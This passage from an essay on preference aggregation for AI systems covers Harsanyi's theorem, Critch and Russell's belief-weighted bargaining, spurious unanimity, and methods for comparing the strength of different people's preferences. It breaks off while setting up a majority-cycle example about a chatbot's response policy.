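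Preferences like these yield a utility function by the method that compared the three holidays, and the value of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The unanimity principle used here says that if everyone finds X at least as good as Y, the objective must rank X at least as high, and strictly higher if anybody prefers X. The theorem concludes that the objective ranks options by

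W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and every weight aᵢ is positive.

An example with two people gives the idea of the proof. Suppose one outcome has a utility of 4 for Alice and 0 for Bob, a second has 0 for Alice and 4 for Bob, and a third has 2 for each. A coin toss between the first two is worth 2 to Alice and 2 to Bob, the same as the third. Both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome, so the objective must be indifferent too. But the objective follows expected utility theory, so it values the toss at the average of the first two outcomes. Therefore

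W(2, 2) = ½ W(4, 0) + ½ W(0, 4).

Multiplying the utilities violates this equation, giving 4 on the left and 0 on the right. Taking the lowest utility also violates it, giving 2 and 0. Adding the utilities satisfies it, giving 4 on both sides. Lotteries with other odds correspond to other points on the straight line between two outcomes, and W has to change at a constant rate along every such line. Only functions of the form aU(Alice) + bU(Bob) + c do that, and unanimity requires a and b to be positive.

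The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A machine that gave Alice a weight of 1,000 and Bob a weight of 1 would satisfy every condition. The weights also mean little by themselves, because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary. Doubling all of Alice's numbers and halving her weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Harsanyi added an axiom that the objective should treat everyone's utilities symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. But equal weights treat people equally only if their utilities are already in a common unit, and finding one is a separate problem.

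### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had published a different argument for equal weights in 1953. Someone who prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, Harsanyi thought, he should choose as if he had the same chance of ending up in any position in society. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, explains that this includes having the tastes and values of the person in that position. A rational chooser would then maximise expected utility, which with n people is

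(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

This is everyone's average utility. It ranks options in the same way as the total unless they differ in how many people exist.

Suppose three people have utilities of 10, 9 and 2 in one society, and 5 each in another. The averages are 7 and 5, so Harsanyi's chooser picks the first. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment, but his choosers do not assign numerical probabilities to positions. They judge each society by its worst position, so they would pick the second. Harsanyi considered this an irrational way to make decisions.

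The equal-chance argument assumes that the chooser can compare Alice's life as Alice experiences it with Bob's life as Bob experiences it. It also treats a loss to one person and a gain to another like two possible results of a single person's gamble. The person with a utility of 2 never agreed to the gamble and gets nothing from the other two people's success. Sen and Williams object that individuals matter no more to a utilitarian than separate petrol tanks do to someone measuring a nation's petrol consumption. The 1955 theorem avoids this objection to the thought experiment because it doesn't require anybody to imagine being someone else, but it doesn't establish equal weights without the symmetry axiom.

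### Why AI researchers cite the theorem

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why the theorem appeals to alignment researchers. Researchers often assume that a capable AI will follow expected utility theory, and they model people in the same way. Unanimity seems a minimal requirement for a machine that serves several people. Together, the three assumptions imply a weighted sum without presupposing utilitarianism. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers people, companies or nations that jointly own an AI system and must agree how much it will favour each of them. If Harsanyi's theorem applied, the owners would only need to negotiate the weights.

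The theorem holds for whatever kind of preference a designer uses, but the resulting objectives differ. In the earlier example, A and B are friends and C has no friends. With self-regarding preferences and equal weights, the objective is g(A) + g(B) + g(C), the sum of what each person gets from their own life. With all-things-considered preferences and equal weights, it is 2g(A) + 2g(B) + g(C). A designer who wanted to use all-things-considered preferences without favouring the friends could give A's and B's utilities a weight of ½ each and keep C's at 1, which restores the first sum.

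This correction doesn't always work. Suppose a singer cares only about her own good, and she has three admirers whose utilities each equal their own good plus half of hers. A concert would raise her good by 1 and lower each admirer's own good by 0.4. Every admirer's utility would rise by 0.1, so all four people want the concert, but the sum of their own goods would fall by 0.2. To make the weighted utilities equal that sum, a designer would have to give the singer's utility a weight of −½, which would violate unanimity. The designer must therefore choose between respecting what everyone wants and counting everyone's good equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to self-regarding preferences, and a machine that used those would cancel the concert.

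### Do the utilities measure welfare?

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) divides the long debate about Harsanyi's theorem into disputes over its ethical meaning and disputes over fair distribution. The best-known dispute about its meaning began in 1976 with an objection from Sen, which Weymark later formalised. Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of people's well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities represent how people choose between lotteries, and they could do this perfectly without measuring how well off anyone is.

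Suppose well-being has its own scale, w, and everyone is cautious about gambling with it, so that their choices fit the utility function u = √w. One outcome gives Alice a well-being of 16 and Bob 0, and another gives Alice 9 and Bob 1. The utilities add up to 4 in both cases, so the outcomes tie under an equal-weight sum. But total well-being is 16 in the first and 10 in the second.

The example assumes that the scale w exists. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, doubts that the word "well-being" referred to any one such scale before decision theory. Utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but their use of the word did not settle how large one improvement was compared with another. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to define the size of differences in well-being, not confusing utility with well-being, and he then showed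 that the overall good was a sum on that scale. Greaves concludes that the dispute is about the meaning of the word, and tentatively that this meaning was indeterminate. Readers who are sure that going from misery to comfort is a bigger gain than going from comfort to luxury, whatever risks anyone would take for either, will still side with Sen.

A machine meant to satisfy preferences can use the sum whichever side is right. But to call the result total welfare, its makers would need to argue that people's caution about gambles reflects how much the outcomes matter to them, and that the preferences concern the people's own good. The mother may have bought shoes instead of a coat out of duty, in which case the utilities fitted to her choices would not meet the second condition, even if everyone accepted Greaves's reply.

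### A fair coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection about fairness. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine that Alice and Bob need equally. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. The equal-weight sum is 1 whether Alice gets the dose, Bob gets it, or a coin toss decides. Many people think the coin toss is better than giving the dose to Alice, because it gives Bob a chance. But under expected utility theory, a lottery cannot rank above both of its prizes. As Greaves notes, critics like Diamond question whether the theory's axioms should govern the overall ranking.

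An indifferent machine could still toss a coin to break the tie, but it would stop if Alice stood to gain 1 per cent more than Bob.

Defenders of the axioms can reply that a real preference for the toss would be unstable. If the coin came up for Alice, the machine would again be about to give her the dose for certain, so it would prefer another toss. Diamond's supporters will answer that the machine should take into account that Bob has had his chance. That is sensible, but it makes "Alice gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Alice gets the dose without a toss" different outcomes, and an objective can rank the first above the second without violating expected utility theory.

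If Bob minds not having had a chance, his utility is lower in the second outcome, and the sum reflects this. If neither person minds, both are indifferent between the two outcomes, and unanimity requires the objective to rank them equally. So someone who thinks fairness matters even when nobody cares about it has to reject the unanimity principle. People usually do care about fairness, and a machine could learn this from them, provided it did not filter out Bob's resentment as a hostile preference.

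### Preferences with gaps

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many people's preferences are incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against a career in law, and still be unable to if the law job paid £1,000 a year more. She isn't indifferent between the two, because then the extra money would make her prefer law. No single utility function represents her preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires her, or an AI, to fill such gaps.

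A designer could keep the sum by letting the combined ranking have gaps too, a possible solution that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention. The designer could represent the woman by several utility functions, some ranking music higher and others law, and have the machine rank two options only when every version of the sum ranks them the same way. This respects her uncertainty but gives the machine less guidance. A small gap in each of a million people's preferences could leave a wide gap in the total, and the machine would need another rule for choices it couldn't rank, such as asking the people concerned.

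*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* shows that the combined objective is still a weighted sum under one kind of incompleteness, where people can rank all certain outcomes but are too unsure of the probabilities to rank every gamble. This result doesn't cover the woman who is torn between music and law, since she would be just as torn if she knew exactly how each career would go. A more serious problem arises when people's probabilities differ.

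### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone, including the machine, assigns the same probabilities to events. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) warns machine-learning researchers that this assumption is easy to miss and that the theorem fails without it.

Suppose a robot can help either Alice or Bob tomorrow, but not both, and its help is worth 1 to each of them. Alice is 90% sure it will rain, and Bob is 90% sure it won't. The robot's own probability of rain is p.

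| Policy | Alice's estimate of her chance | Bob's estimate of his chance | Robot's equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Alice if it rains, otherwise Bob | 90% | 90% | p + (1 − p) = 1 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | ½ + ½ = 1 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the first policy, but the robot is indifferent whatever it believes about the weather, because exactly one person gets help either way.

Unequal weights do not solve the problem in general. Suppose the robot can bring Alice a parcel only if it rains, or with an 80% chance whatever the weather. Alice prefers the first option and Bob doesn't care. If Alice's utility has any positive weight, unanimity requires the robot to prefer the first option too, so it must assign rain a probability above 80%. Suppose the robot can also bring Bob a parcel only if it stays dry, or with an 80% chance whatever the weather. Bob prefers the first option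 and Alice doesn't care, so if Bob's utility has any positive weight, the robot must assign rain a probability below 20%. No probability meets both requirements, so a robot with a single set of beliefs has to give either Alice or Bob a weight of zero.

The economists Hylland and Zeckhauser published a general result of this kind in 1979. The argument also works for much smaller disagreements than Alice and Bob's, such as probabilities of 90% and 89%. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* proves that the problem remains when people are less sure of the probabilities, if some probabilities seem more plausible to them than others. For example, if Alice thought 60% the most plausible chance of rain and Bob thought 59%, the robot would still have to ignore one of them, even if each took the other's figure almost as seriously as their own.

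### Weights that shift towards the better forecaster

Critch and Russell keep unanimity and drop the requirement that the machine judge everything by one set of beliefs. They look for a policy that nobody can improve for one owner without making it worse for the other, when each owner judges by their own probabilities. Their result follows in three steps:

1. The machine can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a region without dents. Any policy on the region's outer edge, where neither owner can gain unless the other loses, maximises a weighted sum of Alice's expected utility by her beliefs and Bob's by his.
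2. Each expected utility is an average over what the machine might observe. What Alice gets after an observation o counts in proportion to P_A(o), the probability she gave it. What Bob gets counts in proportion to P_B(o).
3. The machine can choose its action separately for each observation. After observing o, it therefore maximises

w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[U_A | o] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[U_B | o],

where w_A and w_B are the starting weights and E_A[U_A | o] is the utility Alice would expect after seeing o.

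Alice gave rain a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so if they start with equal weights and it rains, her weight becomes nine times his and the robot helps her. If they had the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights would never change, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's sum.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake whose colour Alice and Bob have not yet seen. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and none 0. Alice is 90% sure it is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If their robot gives all of it to Alice when it is red and all of it to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 they would get by sharing. No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, the robot splits the cake. If she has more than two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour,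 and if she has less than one third, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but one of them would still expect no more than 20.

The policy works like a bet, and the stakes can grow quickly. If Alice thinks each day has a 90% chance of rain and Bob thinks it has a 10% chance, three rainy days multiply the ratio of their weights by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If they started with equal weights, the robot would then deny Bob a benefit of 700 to give Alice a benefit of 1. Bob accepted this at the start because he expected the weather to favour him. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on people's willingness to honour them after the bets have favoured one side.

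*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists further limits. A policy that serves only Alice also meets the definition, so she and Bob still have to bargain over the starting weights, and either may prefer to buy a separate robot. If Bob has seen a weather forecast that Alice hasn't, she may want to trade some of her weight for his information. Both may also misreport their beliefs to gain influence. The formula has the same form as a rule for learning from evidence, so it can be read as treating rain as a sign that Alice's wishes are the right ones to serve. Critch rightly calls this interpretation somewhat unnatural, since predicting the weather well doesn't give anyone a better claim to the robot's help.

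### Agreement for contradictory reasons

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin thought that agreements like Alice and Bob's should not count. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) describes a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them if the people of the poor country want it. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and ideas. The other treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat this as a reason to build it. He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*, because people want the same thing for different reasons.

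The same thing can happen when people choose rules. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes people deciding whether an amendment should need a two-thirds majority. Some want the amendment and believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them. The rest oppose it and believe that more than two thirds of voters do too. Everyone supports the rule, but at least one group must be wrong about the voters. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

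Critch and Russell's cake example supports Mongin. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, or 54 in total, but it always delivers 30, because one of them gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing. Splitting the cake delivers 40. Whatever single probability is used for the colour, the bet leaves the pair 10 worse off than splitting. They both want the bet only because each expects to win the other's half.

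Mongin considers limiting the unanimity principle to cases where people agree about both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes. This removes the impossibility, because the robot no longer has to follow Alice's forecast in one choice and Bob's in another. But he finds that even people who agree about everything can mislead an observer. Suppose an urn contains 10% white balls, and two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say that "odd" is 90% likely, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say this, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls this problem complementary ignorance and warns that it affects unanimity principles restricted in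 this way.

The two people would correct themselves if they told each other what they thought. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have already done this and still disagree. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's theorem that people who started with the same probabilities cannot disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. So if Alice and Bob are reasoning correctly, they must have started with different probabilities, and they may take a long time to agree even if they share more evidence.

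Mongin also extends his objection to cases without any uncertainty. Suppose everybody knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. Cynics welcome the first effect and dislike the second, while sentimentalists feel the reverse, but each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin regards this agreement as spurious too, which goes too far, because nobody is mistaken and both groups will get a result they prefer to having no bridge. Ordinary trade has the same structure, since a buyer wants the book and regrets paying, while the seller wants the money and regrets losing the book. The objection is much stronger when people's beliefs contradict each other, because then at least one of them is wrong about what will happen.

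A machine could avoid spurious unanimity by combining only people's utilities and using its own probabilities. Some welfare economists recommend this approach, and Harsanyi's informed preferences would have a similar effect. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that deferring to people's own beliefs gives worse results for them when the machine is better informed. Mongin objects that these economists do not say where the probabilities should come from. Their source matters little if the machine has a good weather forecast, but a great deal if the question is whether a new law will reduce crime, because the machine could then overrule everyone based on its own opinion.

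How much the agreement should count also depends on whose property is at stake. The cake belongs to Alice and Bob. If they know each other's views and still want to bet, their robot has a reason to carry out the bet, even though it isn't the best way to feed them. They could make the same bet without a robot. The organisation paying for the bridge, however, is supposed to benefit the country, and contradictory hopes are poor evidence that building the bridge will do so.

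Critch is mainly concerned with nations that might share a powerful AI instead of racing to build rival ones. A bet that persuades them to share may be worth making even though their forecasts contradict each other. But the nation whose forecasts turned out worse would soon own part of a system that had almost stopped serving it, and would have a strong reason to build its own.

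## How can the strength of different people's preferences be compared?

Harsanyi's theorem lets a designer add up people's utilities, but the total means little until those utilities are on a common scale. Suppose Ann scores a new park at 3 and a new library at 0, while Ben scores the library at 5 and the park at 0. The library wins 5 to 3. Multiplying Ann's scores by ten would not change any of her choices, but the park would then win 30 to 5.

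Utilities that a machine infers from behaviour have the same defect. In the usual model of choice, only the product β · U affects the probabilities, so doubling all of a person's utilities and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A programmer can set β to 1 for everyone, but this measures the strength of a preference by how consistently the person acts on it. The mother who bought her son shoes nine times out of ten got a utility difference of 2.2. One who buys them 99 times out of 100 gets ln 99, or 4.6. The second mother may care twice as much about her son's feet, or she may just pay more attention in shops.

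An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement that one person's preference is stronger than another's, or that satisfying it is worth more. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish comparisons of level (who is better off) from comparisons of units (who gains or loses more). Adding up people's welfare requires only comparisons of units, while applying a rule that favours the worst-off requires comparisons of level. Some comparisons of both kinds seem obviously true. Greaves and Lederman observe that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that a donor who gives $5 for a mosquito net loses far less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. They conclude that a preference-satisfaction theory of welfare is false if it cannot account for such facts.

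### The similarity postulate

Harsanyi thought that people make these comparisons by imaginative empathy. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprint, he says that we imagine having another person's circumstances, tastes, education and values, and ask how satisfied we would then be. Someone who hates seafood has to imagine eating fish with the tastes of someone who loves it. The method relies on his *similarity postulate*, that it is reasonable to assume people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once we have allowed for known differences like these.

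No observation can confirm the postulate, because nobody has direct access to other people's feelings. Harsanyi replies that we need the same assumption to believe that other people have feelings at all. If everyone else were a mindless robot, the world would look the same to us. We reject that possibility because it would be arbitrary to assume a hidden difference between ourselves and other people without evidence. He thinks it is just as arbitrary to suppose that two people who behave alike get very different amounts of satisfaction from a good dinner.

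The parallel is imperfect, since people can all have feelings without all feeling equally strongly. The postulate is still a sensible default, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that some group of people feels less than the rest. A preference theorist has a different reason to be uneasy with it. It compares feelings of satisfaction, whereas Harsanyi himself insisted that people want real success and not just the belief that they have it. Two mothers may be equally content, but if one has a son in prison and doesn't know it, her preferences are less well satisfied than the other's.

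Harsanyi admits that observers can never fully escape their biases, and compares them to a historian with strong political views who tries to be fair to the past. He expects different observers to usually reach similar, though not identical, conclusions. He also considers inferring people's satisfaction from the laws of psychology, but in 1992 he thought too little was known about those laws. A machine could not start from its own enjoyment of a dinner, as a human observer can, so it would have to use such laws or learn from the comparisons people make, in which case it would learn their biases too.

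### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi also tried to derive the comparisons from preferences alone. If Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish, each may also have a preference between being Makena, with her tastes, eating meat, and being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. Philosophers call this an *extended preference*. If everyone ranked all such lives in the same way, we could use the shared ranking to determine who was better off, and people's choices between lotteries over lives to determine by how much.

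Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects to what this requires people to imagine. Suppose we ask Sue Dean, who was born in 1980, whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare. Nobody born in 1980 could have ruled ancient Egypt or written *Hamlet*, so she has to compare two impossibilities. Greaves and Lederman find this less troubling, because a deluded man can believe that he is David Hume, and whatever explains how he can believe this should also explain how Sue can prefer to be Cleopatra. She can prefer it without thinking it possible, just as a sick person can wish to be well without any hope of recovery.

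Adler also objects that Sue might choose a life for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person who lives it. She might, for example, prefer a noble life of misery on moral grounds. He therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, so that judges rank lives out of concern for the people who live them, using their own views about what makes someone better off. Greaves and Lederman answer that a view about who is better off is a belief, so a theory that derives all welfare from preferences can't be founded on it. Their objection to the theory is fair, but a designer who only wants good estimates could still ask sympathetic judges.

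The larger problem is that people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi argued that our tastes have causes, and that if we included those causes in the description of each life, everyone would rank the lives alike. Broome replied that Harsanyi had confused the causes of a preference with its objects. For example, Olga values learning above money, and Neil values money above learning. The causes of Olga's values also make her prefer an academic's life to a banker's, even when the description of each life includes the person's tastes and the upbringing that produced them. Neil prefers the banker's life under the same descriptions, and more information need not change either of their minds.

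Such disagreements can produce a circle like the one in Sen's theorem. Suppose Neil would be the more brilliant academic and Olga the more successful banker, and everyone's extended preferences reflect this:

1. Everyone would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic.
2. Olga would rather be an academic than a banker.
3. Everyone would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker.
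4. Neil would rather be a banker than an academic.

If welfare follows both unanimous extended preferences and each person's preferences about their own life, the resulting ranking is circular. Neil as an academic would be better off than Olga as an academic, Olga would be better off as an academic than as a banker, Olga as a banker would be better off than Neil as a banker, and Neil would be better off as a banker than as an academic.

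Greaves and Lederman consider three responses and find a problem with each. The theorist can overrule Neil about his own life, but that abandons the preference-satisfaction theory. The theorist can limit comparisons between people's lives to those on which all reasonable people agree, but then one person who thinks education is a curse can block the conclusion that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical uneducated one. Or the theorist can say that fully rational people would all agree, because rational preferences match the facts about who is better off. But the theory was supposed to derive those facts from people's preferences, so this explanation is circular.

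### Putting everyone on the same scale

Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a common scale in the structure of each person's own preferences instead. *Range normalisation* is the best-known way to do this. It sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, and rescales the rest:

u′ = (u − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Nobody can then gain influence by multiplying their scores by ten. But the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose Ann scores option X at 1 and option Y at 0, while Ben scores X at 0 and Y at 1. Their scores already run from 0 to 1, and the options tie. Then someone adds option Z, an incinerator beside Ben's house, which Ann scores at 0 and Ben at −9.

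| Option | Ann's score | Ben's score | Ann, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Z | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X now beats Y, though neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind about either option. Ben dislikes the incinerator so much that his preference for Y over X now takes up only a tenth of his scale.

*Variance normalisation* uses every option to set the scale, and not just the best and the worst. It subtracts each person's average score and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

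u′ = (u − average) / standard deviation.

Variance normalisation hardly helps when there are only three options. Ann's preference for X counts for 2.12 and Ben's for Y counts for 0.22, so X still wins easily. The method helps more when there are many options. Suppose there are 100, and Ann scores half of them at 1 and half at 0, while Ben does the opposite. If the incinerator is then added as the 101st option, each of Ann's preferences counts ten times as much as Ben's under range normalisation, but only about twice as much under variance normalisation.

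The result still depends on which options are listed. If a planner lists ten versions of the incinerator with slightly different chimneys, Ann's preferences count about five and a half times as much as Ben's. This is awkward for a machine that chooses among answers or plans, because nothing determines how many slightly different versions of a plan to list.

Both methods also remove real differences in strength. They would put the two travellers who ranked Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam on the same scale, even if one cared far more about the choice.

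### Is everyone at the top equally well off?

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that preference theorists can't object to treating two people at the bottom of their own rankings as equally badly off. On their theory, utility only measures how high the world ranks in a person's preferences. If Ira and Jill each face the worst outcome they can conceive of, neither has any preference satisfied, so Jill's preferences can't be less satisfied than Ira's. Suppose Jill's preferences then changed to match Ira's, and she was still at the bottom. She would now be as badly off as he is. Since her preferences would be no better or worse satisfied than before, she must have been as badly off as him before the change too.

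The same reasoning applies at the top, and lotteries fix the positions in between, as they did for Bangkok. Hausman concludes that the only correct comparison is the zero-one rule, which is range normalisation over everything a person has ever conceived of. Adding the incinerator to the available options doesn't change this scale if Ben had already thought of it. The rule requires a top and a bottom. Without them, everybody is infinitely far from both ends, so their positions can't be compared. Counting places in a ranking doesn't solve this, because an option has infinitely many lotteries above and below it.

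Hausman thinks the rule gives unacceptable results, and that this is a reason to reject the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare. People who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, because their actual lives fall further short of it, while people who are good at imagining misery come out better off. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, adds the case of two men, one depressed and one happy, who both have their favourite option and so are equally well off under the rule. In a 1996 reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub denies that Hausman has established the rule. She also warns that if unacceptable comparisons are enough to refute a theory of welfare, other plausible theories will fail too.

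Hausman's argument works against anyone who thinks a preference is only a position in a ranking. A theorist can avoid it by saying that preferences also vary in strength. Greaves and Lederman suggest this when they point out that one child can want an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. On this view, Jill may be worse off at the bottom of her ranking than Ira is at the bottom of his, because she hates it more. The theorist then has to explain how anyone could find out whose preference is stronger.

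### Monsters and exaggeration

If preferences can be strong without limit, one person's can outweigh everyone else's. Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, which gains far more from each resource than others lose by giving it up. If each meal is worth 1 to an ordinary person and 10 to the monster, a machine that maximises the total will let everyone else go hungry. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) describes a person who would refuse one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, this preference is infinitely strong and would outweigh everyone else's finite ones. The essay proposes treating it as extremely strong but finite. This is reasonable, but whoever adds up the preferences still has to choose the number.

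Range normalisation stops a utility monster from dominating, because its move from worst outcome to best counts no more than anyone else's. But it also limits the claims of people whose need is greater. A burn victim who wants morphine would have no more influence than a healthy man who cares only about his golf handicap. One reader of Hausman's essay objected that the rule would count a bacterium's rise from its worst state to its best as equal to a person's, although this assumes that bacteria have preferences.

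People can also exploit whichever rule a machine uses. If it adds up raw scores, Ben can ensure that his library wins by scoring it at 500. If it normalises by range, he can gain by hiding how much he dislikes the incinerator. He lost his tie with Ann because he scored the incinerator honestly. If he reports 0 for it instead, his scores become 0, 1 and 0, and the tie returns. This is safe as long as the incinerator has no chance of winning. In general, someone who expects a close contest between two options should put the one they prefer at the top of the scale and the other at the bottom, however little they care about the difference.

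People can even gain by changing their preferences. If a machine maximises a raw total, people who develop intense cravings benefit because the machine will devote more resources to satisfying them. Under range normalisation over a fixed list, a person with one overwhelming fear has less influence over everything else, and would gain influence by overcoming that fear.

### Risk, money and time

An AI that doesn't rely on people's own scores can look at their behaviour for signs of how strong their preferences are. Harsanyi favoured looking at the risks people take. He describes a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the stake, but the man must want it at least 1,000 times as much as he minds losing $5, perhaps because he badly needs the deposit on a car. Harsanyi would also give high priority to someone who had risked their life to escape a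 government that barred them from university, because taking that risk suggests a strong desire to study.

The risk measures the education against what the person stood to lose. Let G be the gain from an education and L the loss from dying instead of staying at home, and suppose that the escape fails, fatally, with probability p. It is worth attempting if

(1 − p) · G > p · L, or G > L · p / (1 − p).

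At p = 10%, the attempt is worthwhile only if G is more than a ninth of L. If life at home is wretched, L is small, and even a modest wish to study would justify the attempt. A contented student might want the education more and still stay home. Temperament matters too, since a timid person may refuse a risk that a bold one with the same hopes would accept. People also misjudge the odds.

Money has a similar flaw. The most that a person will pay for something is roughly

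strength of the preference / value of a dollar to that person.

How much people will pay for something depends on their wealth as well as on how strongly they want it. Suppose that, on some common scale, a winter coat is worth 50 to a homeless girl and each of her few dollars is worth 10. She will pay $5 for the coat. A better bottle of wine is worth only 1 to a billionaire, but each of his dollars is worth a thousandth, so he will pay $1,000 for it. The economists' test is whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers. Center on Long-Term Risk shows the test's limits with the example of a billionaire and a girl without a coat. The girl could never repay him for the coat, so buying it for her fails the test, although most people think he should. Greaves and Lederman say the test amounts to assuming that an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good, whatever their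 wealth. An economist can correct for wealth, but only by estimating what a dollar is worth to each person, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

A machine can use response time as evidence of how strong a preference is, without asking people for money or bets. People often choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and hesitate when two seem about equally good. A system that shows someone two answers could therefore record how long they take to choose as well as which answer they choose. But some people read slowly or deliberate over everything, and some click quickly because they are bored. Comparing each response with that person's own average would help correct for these habits, but this is another form of normalisation, and it also removes any real difference between someone who cares strongly about most things and someone who cares about very little.

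Sevilla hopes to solve the problem by looking at the brain. If the same type of brain state always accompanies the same attitude towards one's life, then similar states in two people would indicate similar attitudes. He leaves open whether any single attitude sums up how well a person's life is going. Until someone finds such an attitude, the best evidence probably comes from several imperfect signs that agree. For example, if a sick woman would spend most of her savings on a treatment, accept a dangerous operation and decide without hesitating, she probably has a strong preference for recovery, because wealth, boldness and impatience together are unlikely to explain all three signs.

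### When a rough comparison is enough

Harsanyi pointed out that people have to make these comparisons, even if they make them badly. Someone with too little food for a family has to judge who is hungriest, and can't let everyone starve because of philosophical doubts. Many decisions need only rough comparisons. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, represents these with an incomplete ranking, which puts some people's situations above others' and leaves other pairs unranked.

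Suppose a machine estimates that curing Ann's severe illness is worth 500 units and sparing Ben a mild inconvenience is worth 1, but its comparison of their scales could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Curing Ann is then worth between 50 and 5,000 times as much as sparing Ben, so the machine can safely help Ann. If the best estimate were 3 to 1, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 30, and the machine couldn't determine whom to help.

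Even a comparison that is clear between two people can become uncertain when many people are involved. If Ann's cure would inconvenience N people like Ben, and the same error could affect the estimate for all of them, curing her gives the higher total when N is below 50 and the lower total when N is above 5,000. Between those numbers, either total could be higher. A system with millions of users would often have to weigh a serious harm to one person against trivial benefits to a great many, and an error of a factor of ten could then reverse the result.

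Widespread agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. Narens and Luce (1983) observe that two people agree more about whose preference is stronger as they get to know each other. They suspect that this is the main reason people think such comparisons are possible, and argue that people are probably mistaken to think so. A couple who always agree about which of them cares more about where they eat may only have developed a convention for settling it.

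Moreover, the clearest cases may not involve comparing preferences at all. Hausman sees little reason to think that everyday judgements about who is better off concern how fully anyone's preferences are satisfied. Most people would give bread to a hungry boy before giving a new temple bell to a monk on a two-week fast, because food is a more urgent need than a bell. They would do so even if they were certain that the monk wanted the bell more than the boy wanted the bread.

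## Can a group's rankings be combined into one ranking?

If a designer doubts that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences, they could ask people only to rank their options. The economist Kenneth Arrow took this approach in 1951 because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. When there are two options, the one that more people prefer can win, but with three or more, majority votes can contradict one another.

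### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose three raters, Joan, Omar and Ruth, have to decide what a chatbot should do when someone asks whether assisted dying should be legal. The chatbot could take a side, give both sides, or decline to answer.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Take a side | Give both sides | Decline |
| Omar | Give both sides | Decline | Take a side |
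| Ruth | Decline | Take a side | Give both sides |

Ruth thinks a chatbot should stay out of the matter, but if it has to answer, she would rather read a definite opinion than a bland survey.

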